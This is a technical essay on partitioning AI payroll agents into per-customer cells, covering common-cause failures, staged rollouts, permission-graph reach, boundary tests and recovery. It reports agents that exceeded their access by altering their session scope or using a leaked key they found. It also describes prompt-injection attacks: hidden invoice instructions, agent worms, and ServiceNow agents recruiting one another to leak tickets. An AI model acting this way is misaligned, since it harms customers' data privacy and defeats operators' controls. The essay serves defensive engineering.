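A single-customer credential limits an incident to one employer only if the cause is confined to that employer's instance. If customer 17's instance misreads an oddly worded ticket, the other 199 employers are unaffected. But if a new version of the model starts applying a tax rule wrongly, all 200 instances can make the same mistake, even though each credential covers only one customer. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several cells fail because of something they share.

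### The arithmetic for 200 equal customers

The usual tool for estimating the effect is the beta-factor model from nuclear safety, which Fleming (1974) proposed in *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems*. The model treats a fixed share of failures as having a common cause, and assumes that a common cause always makes every component fail.

To apply the idea to the payroll firm, let s be the number of customers in each cell and b the share of incidents that strike all cells. The expected number of customers harmed per incident is then

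H = (1 − b) × s + b × 200.

| Customers per cell | b = 0 | b = 0.01 | b = 0.05 | b = 0.20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 2.99 | 10.95 | 40.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 11.9 | 19.5 | 48 |
| 20 | 20 | 21.8 | 29 | 56 |
| 200 (no partition) | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

With b = 0.05, dividing the firm into ten-customer cells cuts the expected harm from 200 customers to 19.5. Making the cells ten times smaller, with one customer each, cuts it by only another 44%, to 10.95. The second term, b × 200 = 10, doesn't depend on cell size, so no choice of cell size can bring the expected harm below 10.

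Finer cells are still worth having when some causes strike every cell. Going from ten customers per cell to one saves 8.55 customers per incident when b is 0.05, almost as many as the 9 it saves when there are no common causes. Common causes add harm that finer cells don't reduce. A firm with ten-customer cells would gain more from giving each customer its own cell, which would reduce the harm from 19.5 customers per incident to 10.95, than from halving b, which would reduce it to 14.75. Once every customer has its own cell, the firm can still reduce b, and halving it would bring the harm down from 10.95 to about 6.

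The average also doesn't show how unevenly the harm is spread across incidents. Out of 100 incidents, 95 would harm one customer each and five would harm all 200. Those five would account for 1,000 of the 1,095 cases of harm, and each would be as bad as the worst incident possible before the firm partitioned its agent.

### Where could a value for b come from?

The 0.05 figure is an assumption. Nobody appears to have published a measured value for AI agents, and publicised incidents can't supply one because they don't reliably show how many incidents stayed in one cell.

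Borrowing a value from another industry is risky too, because the original beta is the share of each component's failures that have a common cause, while b is a share of all incidents. Suppose each customer suffers 100 incidents, five of them from common causes. The firm would count 95 × 200 = 19,000 separate incidents but only five common ones, because the same five appear in every customer's records. So b would be about 0.00026, and the expected harm with single-customer cells would be 1.05 customers, rather than the 10.95 expected when b is 0.05. For b to be 0.05, common causes would have to account for 91% of each customer's incidents.

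That would be pessimistic for pumps, which wear out at different times. It is much harder to say whether it is pessimistic for agents, because 200 instances share every flaw in their model.

The model also exaggerates in assuming that a common cause spares nobody. Records from nuclear plants show that common causes often leave some components working, and the beta-factor model tends to overstate the danger for groups of more than three or four. A more flexible approach gives each cell a chance p of suffering harm when a common cause strikes:

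H = (1 − b) × s + b × p × 200.

If a model update mishandled only weekly pay, and a quarter of the employers paid weekly, p would be 0.25 and the expected harm with single-customer cells would fall to 3.45. The firm can estimate p for a particular fault more easily than b, because it knows which customers use which features.

### One large cell can undo a hundred small ones

So far every cell has had the same number of customers. Suppose instead that 100 customers pay for their own cells and the other 100 share a pool, where the agent holds one credential for all of them. If incidents follow tickets, and each customer sends about as many as the next, half of all incidents will happen in the pool. Leaving common causes aside, the expected harm is

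½ × 100 + ½ × 1 = 50.5 customers.

The firm would have 101 cells with an average of just under two customers, which would make the partitioning look better than it is. With b = 0.05, the expected harm rises from 50.5 to 58. In general, each cell contributes to expected harm in proportion to the square of its size, because a larger cell has more incidents and each incident harms more customers. Splitting the pool into ten groups of ten would cut the original 50.5 to 5.5 without changing the 100 small cells, so a firm that can add only a few more cells should start by splitting the largest.

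The result depends on incidents being more likely in cells with more tickets. If setup mistakes caused most incidents, each of the 101 cells would be equally likely to have an incident, and the expected harm would be about two customers.

Giving each customer its own cell can still leave the cells very uneven when measured by number of employees. Suppose the payroll firm serves 199 employers with 50 employees each and one with 10,050. If a cell's chance of an incident is proportional to its headcount, the expected harm per incident is 5,075 of the 20,000 employees, nearly all of it because of the large employer. AWS recommends capping cell size and keeping it consistent, and suggests adding a second value to the partition key when one customer outgrows a cell. The payroll firm could combine the customer number with a pay group, such as the staff of one warehouse. If every resulting group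 had 50 employees, the expected harm would fall to 50 employees per incident.

### What 200 agent cells have in common

#### The model and the prompt

Wyman and Johnson explain in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design* why digital controls made nuclear engineers more worried about common causes of failure. When hardware has a common weakness, the failures often come at different times, which gives operators a chance to react, but identical software in identical systems can fail everywhere at once.

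Agents resemble the software in this respect, although a shared flaw has no effect until an input triggers it. Such inputs are common in payroll. A tax authority may send the same notice to every employer, and all 200 may run payroll on the last Friday of the month. An attacker can also send them all the same invoice with the same hidden instruction. A model may respond differently to the same text on different runs, so perhaps 60 instances would obey the instruction and 140 wouldn't. The credentials would have played no part in protecting those 140.

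#### Tools and skills

A skill is a packaged set of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. If someone edits the skill for changing bank details and accidentally removes the confirmation call, every instance that loads the skill will skip that call. A shared tool carries the same risk. At Asana, a bug in one server mixed up customers' data.

#### Configuration that copies itself everywhere

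Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 is a well-documented case of separate regions failing together. In each region, Google runs a copy of Service Control, which checks requests against policies such as usage quotas. According to Google's incident report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces, the failure developed over two weeks:

1. On 29 May, Google added a feature to Service Control and released the code region by region. The code had a bug, but it ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and none arrived during the release.
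2. On 12 June, a policy change with blank fields entered the system. Google copies this data around the world, and it reached every region within seconds.
3. Each region's copy of Service Control read the blank fields, ran the faulty code and crashed repeatedly.

Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes and switched off the faulty code everywhere within 40. One large region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover, because so many programs restarted at once that they overloaded the database. Google's public status page was also down, so customers heard nothing official for about an hour.

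The regions had separate software and databases, and Google had released the code cautiously, but it hadn't applied the same caution to the data. The payroll firm could easily make the same mistake, because a prompt or a list of permitted tools looks like a setting rather than a program. If all 200 cells read their prompt from one table, anyone who edits that table changes the prompt in every cell within a few seconds.

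#### The control plane

The control plane sets up every cell, so a faulty instruction from it can reach all of them. An attacker who takes it over may be able to issue credentials for any customer. A coordinator poses a similar risk to the cells where it can start work.

#### Messages between agents

When agents can write to one another, a problem in one cell can spread to many. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, studied self-spreading attacks among agents built on three open-source frameworks. The agents kept notes in files, reread them on a schedule, and posted messages in channels that other agents could see. After one message from an outsider, an attack passed through three agents in a row with no further human action, both within each framework and in a chain that crossed frameworks.

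The agents only read, wrote and sent what their permissions allowed, so the attack required no stolen password or conventional software flaw. At the payroll firm, each instance could carry the attack using only its own customer's credential. Zha and Wang also got an infected agent with few privileges to pass instructions to a more privileged one, which carried them out with its own permissions. An instance in customer 17's cell might similarly influence the agent that investigates outages.

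The attack worked every time on both models tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Operators can infer little about today's agents from those 100% rates, because both models are well behind current ones and the paper doesn't report the number of trials. The effect of removing the connection should apply better to current agents. When the researchers disabled messaging in one framework, the attack stayed in the first agent's files but spread no further. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of agent security, similarly warn that faulty or hostile output can cascade from one agent to the next.

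The payroll firm's 200 instances have no reason to talk to each other, so a problem is more likely to spread through a staff chat channel where every instance posts updates and reads what others have posted. The firm can let instances post there without letting them read.

### Updating a few cells at a time

AWS advises releasing changes in waves, starting with as little as one cell, and undoing the change at any sign of trouble. For the payroll firm, a wave could include two customers, followed by 20 more and then the remaining 178, with a wait after each of the first two waves. Suppose an update is bad and each wait has an 80% chance of revealing it. The expected number of customers harmed is

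0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 22 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 200 = 13.1,

compared with 200 if the firm updates everyone at once. Waves lower the average harm because the firm stops a bad update before most customers receive it.

The 80% is also an assumption, and the second wait may well do worse than the first, since it has to catch the errors the first one missed. Google released its code to every region without the bug appearing. Some payroll errors appear only in the monthly pay run, so a two-day wait would miss them, and waiting for a pay run after each wave could stretch an update over two months. The firm could instead put invented employees in a test cell and run a whole tax year of payroll for them in an afternoon. AWS suggests similar artificial workloads for the first cell in a release.

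Some faults would still get through. If a new model is easier to deceive, a week without incidents is little evidence of safety unless someone has tried to deceive it. Waiting also leaves customers exposed when the update fixes a known security flaw, and the last 178 customers are exposed the longest. For urgent fixes, the firm should keep the waves but shorten the waits between them.

Google now plans to spread globally copied data gradually as well, so that it has time to detect problems. As another remedy, it wants Service Control to "fail open", so that requests still go through when a check breaks. That is sensible for a usage quota, but it would be dangerous for the payroll firm to do the same with the check that keeps customer 17's instance out of customer 18's records. If that check breaks, the system must refuse every request.

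An operator also can't stage changes that its suppliers make. Google Cloud (2026) reported that on 27 February a configuration change to a safety filter disrupted all the Gemini models on its Vertex AI service, mainly in the United States, for nearly two hours. A customer with 200 separate cells would have been unable to control when each one received that change.

### Do separate control planes and different models help?

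The firm could also split what the cells share. It could run two control planes with 100 customers each, or use one model in half the cells and a different model in the other half. Either would reduce the number of customers that one fault could harm from 200 to 100.

Using two models may not reduce the average harm, however, because each model has its own flaws. If each has one serious flaw a year, a firm with one model has one incident that harms 200 customers, while a firm that splits its customers evenly between two models has two incidents that harm 100 each. The total is the same, or higher if the second model is worse than the first. The firm with two models also has to write and test its prompts twice.

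Diversity works much better in a nuclear plant, where Wyman and Johnson partly credit it with helping systems cope with past common-cause failures. Redundant safety systems do the same job, so when one fails, another that works differently can still do it. But customer 18's instance can't take over customer 17's payroll. To get the same benefit, the payroll firm would need both models to work on the same task. One model could propose a change of bank details and the other could review it, so a fraudulent change would go through only if both failed to detect the fraud. Because models respond differently to the same request, this arrangement has a reasonable chance of catching errors.

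Different models may still share a component or a vulnerability. The Google safety filter served every Gemini model, from 2.0 Flash-Lite to the 3.0 Pro preview, so customers who spread their work across several of them gained no protection. The attack that Zha and Wang studied worked on models from two companies.

Separate control planes have a similar weakness if they run the same software. On 20 October 2026, a data centre in Google's London region lost mains power and its backup generators didn't start. Google Cloud traced the generator failure to the active and standby controllers, which ran identical logic. A standby helps if the active controller breaks, but neither had broken. Both detected voltage on a supply line that engineers had disconnected for repairs, and treated the mains as available.

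So two control planes protect the payroll firm mainly against a stolen administrator's login, and only if no login works on both. A bug in the software they share could still reach all 200 cells, unless the firm updates one control plane well before the other.

AWS also advises building cells that keep running on their last known settings when the control plane is down. In the London outage, services failed even in zones that still had power, partly because they depended on control systems in the zone that had lost it. Running on the last known settings protects cells when the control plane stops responding, but not when it is working and sends every cell the wrong settings.

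### Shuffle sharding

Cloud engineers can also use shuffle sharding to limit how many customers one bad request can harm. Each customer gets a random selection of servers, so two customers often share one server but rarely share them all. AWS compares this to dealing hands of cards, where each additional matching card is much less likely than the last. *Shuffle Sharding*, from the documentation for the open-source monitoring system Cortex, recommends the technique to keep a tenant that exhausts a server's memory from affecting everyone else.

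Say the payroll firm has eight servers and each customer uses two of them. With four fixed pairs, each pair serves 50 customers. If a request from customer 17 crashes both of its servers, the other 49 customers on that pair lose service too. If each customer's pair is instead chosen at random from the 28 possible pairs, only about seven other customers will have the same two servers and lose service. About 85 more will lose one server and can carry on with the other.

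That works because a crash removes something the customer can get elsewhere. A stolen credential is different. If each server holds credentials for every customer it serves, and an attacker uses customer 17's tickets to take over both of its servers, the attacker gains the authority of everyone who uses *either* one:

| | Four fixed pairs | Random pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other customers who lose all service if both servers crash | 49 | About 7 |
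| Customers whose records an attacker can reach from both servers | 50 | About 93 |

Overlapping groups therefore reduce outages but nearly double the attacker's reach. They can also let an attack spread to the rest of the firm, because each captured server has customers who also use other servers. With fixed pairs, an attack can't spread this way beyond the pair.

AWS says operators can use shuffle sharding inside a cell but not across cells, because cells shouldn't share state. The payroll firm could use shuffle sharding for servers that only calculate tax and hold no credentials or stored records. The firm could also use it for agent environments if the credential proxy kept every real credential elsewhere and each session could act for only one customer. It would then depend on sessions on the same server staying isolated from each other.

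### What do smaller cells cost?

Smaller cells don't necessarily need more hardware. AWS points out that a service with 30 servers can still have 30 after an operator divides it into cells. It describes cell size as a compromise, because a cell has to be large enough for the biggest customer and for economies of scale, yet small enough to test at full load. Most of the extra expense comes from having to update, monitor and repair each copy of the service.

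The harm formula gives a rough budget for adding cells. Going from 20 cells of ten customers to 200 cells of one saves 8.55 customers per incident when b is 0.05. If the firm had two incidents a year and each harmed customer cost it £5,000, it would save £85,500 a year, or £475 for each of the 180 additional cells. These inputs are invented, and the calculation leaves out the special damage done when one employer sees another's salaries. But the example shows why the firm might give every customer its own credential, which costs little, and still let groups of customers share servers.

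Configuration errors can cancel the benefit of smaller cells. If engineers set up cells by hand and make a mistake in 1% of them, the chance of at least one faulty cell is 18% with 20 cells and 87% with 200. Most mistakes would only stop something from working. The dangerous mistake is giving a cell a credential that opens everything, because any incident in that cell can then harm all 200 customers. If 1% of the single-customer cells had such a credential, the expected harm would rise from 10.95 to about 12.8. At 4.5%, or nine cells out of 200, it would reach 19.5, and the firm would be no better off than with 20 correctly configured cells.

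Automation is the obvious answer. AWS describes a few engineers who manage more than 1,000 Agent Spaces from templates, using a pipeline that creates a space whenever their company registers a new application. AWS doesn't report the cost or how often a space ends up with the wrong permissions.

Templates replace many small, independent mistakes with a few that every cell shares. An engineer who types 200 policies by hand may get two of them wrong, but one who puts an asterisk in the template where the customer number belongs gets all 200 wrong, and the pipeline installs them without flagging the error. The default roles in AWS's AgentCore toolkit had this kind of flaw. Templates are still the better choice, because the firm can check one template far more thoroughly than 200 separate policies. It should require a second engineer to approve each change and release the new version in waves,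 as it would a new model. A new customer's cell should get the latest version that has gone through a pay run without problems, even if a newer one is available.

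## How can an operator check that the boundaries hold, and recover one cell when they do not?

PocketOS and Amazon learned what their credentials could access only after an agent had used them. The payroll firm can find out earlier by checking each instance's permissions to see what it can reach, and then trying to retrieve other customers' data from each cell.

### Computing what an instance can reach

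The calculation starts with every credential the instance can obtain, including keys in files it can open and tokens it can request. For each one, the operator notes which records it opens and which other identities it leads to. An instance can gain another identity by taking on a role, by changing the code of a program that runs under a role, or by calling an agent that has one. The operator repeats this for each new identity and stops when a round adds nothing. If Ids(i) is the set of identities that instance i can end up using, its own included, and Direct(j) is the data that identity j can open by itself, then

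Reach(i) = the union of Direct(j) over every j in Ids(i).

Shi and colleagues cite studies that define blast radius similarly, as every resource a subject can access in a permission graph.

Suppose the payroll firm adds a second agent that writes letters confirming an employee's job and salary, which people need when they apply for a mortgage. Every customer's instance may call it. The graph for customer 17 has four links:

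| Identity | Permission | Leads to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customer 17's instance | Read and write | Customer 17's records |
| Customer 17's instance | Call | Letter agent |
| Letter agent | Act as | Letter role |
| Letter role | Read | Employee records at all 200 customers |

Someone who reviewed only the instance's own permissions would approve the first two rows, because one stays in the cell and the other mentions no data. But the instance could request a letter about an employee number that belongs to customer 18, and the letter agent would return that person's name, job and salary. The database would allow this because the letter role can read those records. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes permissions, which name interfaces, from effects, which name consequences. The operator should mark the last row as the place where the path leaves the cell.

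To close the path, the letter agent should take the customer number from the signed token of the session that called it, and use a credential for that customer only. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proves more generally that if each agent in a chain can pass on only part of its own authority, no agent further down can reach more than the one that called it. The letter agent breaks that condition because it has its own role.

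Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a product for building agents, allows a similar path. According to *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (Shamir, 2026), an agent built there can log in to other systems with the credentials of the employee who made it. A junior colleague with permission to use the agent may reach data that only the maker is authorized to open. A colleague who can edit the agent can do more, because they can change its instructions while it keeps using the maker's credentials. Shamir's company sells software that finds such paths, but the point doesn't depend on that software.

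NCC Group's free tool *Principal Mapper* can do part of the work on AWS. It draws an account's users and roles as a graph and follows the links between them. It can find, for example, a user who lacks permission to read a file but can start a server that has it. With AWS's own tool, IAM Access Analyzer, the operator selects sensitive resources, and the tool checks daily which users and roles in the company can access them. AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* explains how the tool combines all the policies that apply to a user or role, but describes no search along chains of roles. The tool would presumably list the letter role as having access to customer 18's records, and the firm would have to check separately who can call the letter agent.

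The computed reach is only a minimum, because these tools miss paths. Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025) catalogued 65 ways for an AWS identity to gain further permissions, including 27 that no open-source tool it evaluated detected. Principal Mapper misses one of the 65 in which an identity creates an AgentCore code interpreter, gives it a more powerful role and runs code in it. Shamir's software omits links it can't confirm, such as some shared connections, to avoid false alarms, so an empty result doesn't prove that a cell is closed. Datadog Security Labs also publishes practice environments with known paths, some of them across accounts, so operators can see which ones their own tool finds.

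The graph also goes out of date. *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities* (Parisel, 2026) studied how the permissions of software identities changed in a large Azure tenant and found persistent escalation patterns that a single snapshot doesn't show. The payroll firm should therefore recompute each instance's reach every night and before it releases a new tool or agent.

### Links made of text

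Some paths don't appear in a permission graph at all. AppOmni, a security company, demonstrated one in ServiceNow, a widely used system for handling support tickets. The Hacker News (2025) reported the finding that November. The attack worked like this:

1. A user who could create tickets, but couldn't read other people's, wrote a hidden instruction in a new ticket.
2. An administrator asked an agent to categorise that ticket. This agent could read tickets and summarise them, and not much else.
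3. The instruction told it to find another agent if it couldn't do the job alone, and it recruited one that could edit records.
4. The second agent copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the attacker's own ticket, where the attacker could read them.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. By default, ServiceNow puts agents published in the same place on one team, which let the agents find each other. The company confirmed this was intended and clarified its documentation. AppOmni advises operators to split agents into small teams by task and require approval for powerful tools.

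No permission connected the attacker to the confidential ticket, but the attacker could write text that the administrator's agent would read. An operator should therefore add a link to the graph wherever someone in one cell can write something that an agent outside that cell reads. At the payroll firm, customer 17's error messages go to a log that the outage agent reads, so customer 17 has a link to the outage agent and to everything that agent can reach. The operator should assume that the link can carry a successful attack, even though it may never do so.

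### Asking for another customer's record

A permission graph can't show a bug in the code that enforces the permissions, like the one in Asana's server. To find such a bug, the firm has to send requests that should fail. It can add an invented employee with a unique name to each customer's payroll, then try to retrieve customer 18's invented employee from customer 17's cell. If the name comes back in any form, the boundary has failed.

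The test has to cover every route to the data, because one may enforce a limit that another ignores. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) planted notes with unique markers in MemClaw, a memory service they had built for agents. The service separates tenants, and within a tenant it separates groups of agents. The boundary between tenants held. But when an agent limited to its own group requested another group's note by its ID, the service returned it. The code that handled these requests identified the agent but checked only the tenant. The operator fixed it the next day, and 36 new attempts all failed.

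In an earlier round of that study, all 164 attempts to fetch a note that should have been off limits succeeded, but that round used a key entitled to the whole tenant, so it couldn't show whether the limits on a single agent worked. Tests need to use the credential that the agent will actually hold. The researchers also checked that 36 requests from an agent with wider rights still succeeded. Without such a check, a broken service that refused every request would pass. Arceo and Narsing likewise sent 300 permitted queries alongside 300 that tried to cross between tenants.

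#### Leaving the model out of the test

If a tester asks the payroll agent for customer 18's salaries and it declines, that shows how the model behaved that day, but not whether the boundary would have stopped the request. Baig and colleagues assume that the attacker fully controls which tools the agent calls and with what values. The firm can test under the same assumption by replacing the model with a script. The script runs inside customer 17's cell, with the instance's credential and network access, and calls every tool directly with the worst values the tester can think of. The test passes only if the server's own records show that it refused each call or returned nothing from another customer.

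Testing with prompts alone also misses other routes for a leak. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) reports that no malicious prompt extracted another tenant's planted documents, but notes that this result does not cover a stolen database credential or a shared log, for which it defines separate tests. The payroll firm's script should try both routes.

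A check can itself be faulty. Baig and colleagues found that an earlier version of one of their checks recorded the same verdict whatever the database returned, so it could never fail. The firm can guard against this by removing the customer filter in a test environment and confirming that the alarm goes off.

The whole set should run again after every new tool or database change. The hotel system that Baig and colleagues studied keeps a handwritten list of which tables belong to tenants and how. When they began comparing the list with the live database on every run, they found three wrong entries, one of which had caused the system to return deleted records.

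With 200 customers and 30 tools, testing every customer's cell against every other customer with every tool would take 1,194,000 requests. Testing each cell against only one other customer would take 6,000 and should still expose a missing filter or a wildcard in a policy. It would probably miss a credential mistakenly given access to customers 17 and 63 alone, but that access would show up in the permission graph.

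### What the logs have to record

Tests show whether a boundary held when someone tried it, so operators also need monitoring for the rest of the time. In the trials by Baig and colleagues, 12 agents obtained another hotel's data by changing which hotel their session could access. The researchers' first detector caught the five that had pointed to a different scope file from the one they were given, but missed the seven that had altered the scope they already held. The researchers found all 12 when they checked which scope was in force at each call.

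They also found that the log could name the wrong agent. It identified each caller by the credential presented, as the researchers say most production logs do, so when one agent borrowed a neighbour's session, the log recorded its actions under the neighbour. One agent that had behaved properly appeared to have obeyed a malicious instruction. The researchers caught the error from the timing, because each trial's calls should have fallen within a few minutes of one another. An operator who trusted such a log might shut down customer 18's cell while the misbehaving agent in customer 17's kept running.

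For each call, the payroll firm should record four things:

- the microVM that sent the request, identified by the network rather than by anything the agent supplies;
- the session whose credential it used;
- the customer whose records the database filter allowed;
- the customer whose ticket started the session.

Any disagreement among them should raise an alarm. The last two matter for people who, like the accountant, are allowed to see several customers' data. Her permissions allow a query for customer 18's payslips during work on customer 17's ticket, and a log that lists only the tables involved wouldn't show anything odd.

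### Planted credentials

An operator can also leave a fake key where an intruder would find it. The key opens nothing, and no legitimate job needs it, so its use is a strong sign of trouble. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested this on AI agents that were trying to export records from a mock service. The service had a debugging page that leaked a real key. The main study compared three versions of that page, with 20 runs of a small open-weight model on each:

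| Debugging page | Runs that exported the records | Runs in which the agent lost access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaked the real key | 20 | 0 |
| Removed | 0 | 0 |
| Returned a planted key | 0 | 19 |

Removing the leak provided all of the protection. The planted key added detection and an automatic 15-minute block on any client that used it. The planted key's position also mattered. In an earlier trial, with one run for each version, agents ignored fake files placed near the real leak and went directly to the real key.

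Ghifiardi then had groups of agents attack the service. In one engagement, three of the five attacking agents used the planted key. Each lost access when it first used the key, 39 to 59 seconds after the service had handed it over. The service denied their 58 later requests, while other agents kept their access. No agent exported any records, but this is little evidence that the defence works, because every export request in that engagement went to an address that didn't exist.

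In a different engagement, the response also cut off an agent doing legitimate work. The agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it visited the debugging page and used the key it found there instead. Planted credentials rely on honest users having no reason to touch them, but an AI agent may try a key just because it looks useful.

Even a low rate of such mistakes would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the payroll firm handles 5,000 tickets a year, and an uncompromised instance mistakenly uses the planted key once in every 1,000 tickets. Suppose also that attackers take over two instances a year, with a 95% chance of using the key each time. The firm would get about seven alarms a year, five of them with no attacker involved. These rates are invented because nobody has measured them for a system like this, and the study used small models that may make this mistake more often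 than those a firm would deploy.

An automatic response therefore has to be easy to reverse. Ghifiardi recommends treating use of the bait as strong but inconclusive evidence and suspending only the client that used it. At the payroll firm, that would mean pausing one instance and passing its ticket to a person. Those five alarms would still be worth reading, because an instance that uses a key it happened to find has done what the PocketOS agent did, and the next key it finds might be real.

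The credential proxy should make such mistakes rarer. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes a prototype in which the software that runs the tools keeps the real credentials, and the model sees only planted ones. An agent set up this way never has to choose between two keys, because it can use its tools without supplying one. The firm could also plant a different key in each cell. If customer 17's planted key appeared in a request from customer 18's cell, the firm would know that something had crossed between the two cells.

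### Shutting down one cell

Suppose customer 17's instance starts overwriting bank details at 14:00 and the firm notices at 16:30. The firm should revoke the cell's credentials before it stops the instance, because an attacker may have copied a credential and because the next request for the session would start another microVM.

Partitioning makes this harder in one respect. If a single AWS role serves all 200 customers, with a tag to tell them apart, disabling the role would stop payroll for everyone. The firm needs a rule that refuses only the sessions tagged for customer 17:

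```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "*",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEquals": {"aws:PrincipalTag/TenantID": "17"}
  }
}
```

On AWS a refusal overrides any permission, so this disables even temporary credentials already issued. It also blocks new sessions for customer 17, and the firm would remove it once the cell was clean. Database passwords and bank keys don't go through AWS's permission system, so the firm has to change those separately.

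The instance may also have passed work to others. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that suspicious behaviour should invalidate active tokens along the whole chain of delegation. For customer 17, that includes any token the letter agent received from the instance, along with scheduled jobs the instance created. The firm can look for further damage along every path out of the cell that is marked on the permission graph. Before stopping the instance, the firm should save its files and logs, since AWS destroys the microVM when the session ends.

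### Restoring one customer's data

If customer 17 has its own database, the firm can restore it to 13:59 and leave the other 199 alone. In a shared database, the same step would erase two and a half hours of everyone's work. The firm would instead have to restore the backup into an empty database and copy customer 17's rows from there into the live tables. This is slow and easy to get wrong, especially where two employers share one person's record. The difficulty is a good reason to give each customer separate storage, even if customers share servers.

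Restoring also removes legitimate changes. If customer 17's payroll manager added three new employees at 15:00, someone has to enter them again, which is straightforward only if the log separates the manager's changes from the agent's. The agent's memory, search index and saved files also need to go back to their 13:59 state, or a poisoned note in them could cause the same failure again. Restoring a backup cannot recover wages already sent to the wrong account, or make salaries private again after an outsider has read them.

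The backups have to be somewhere the cell's credentials can't delete them. According to Crane, one request at Railway deleted a volume and its backups together. The payroll firm could keep its backups in a separate cloud account where the cells have no permissions, and have a program there collect them from each cell. It should also set a minimum retention period that even this program can't shorten. The period has to be longer than a mistake can go unnoticed, and a wrong tax code might go unnoticed until the end of the tax year. Because the account would hold all 200 payrolls, each customer's backup needs its own encryption key.

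Before reopening the cell, the firm should issue new credentials and repeat the tests with the invented employee. It should also practise the whole procedure on an invented customer and time it. If restoring one cell took 40 minutes, recovering from a fault in all 200 would take more than five days one at a time, or about 13 hours ten at a time. The firm would have to start with customers who have a pay run the next morning.
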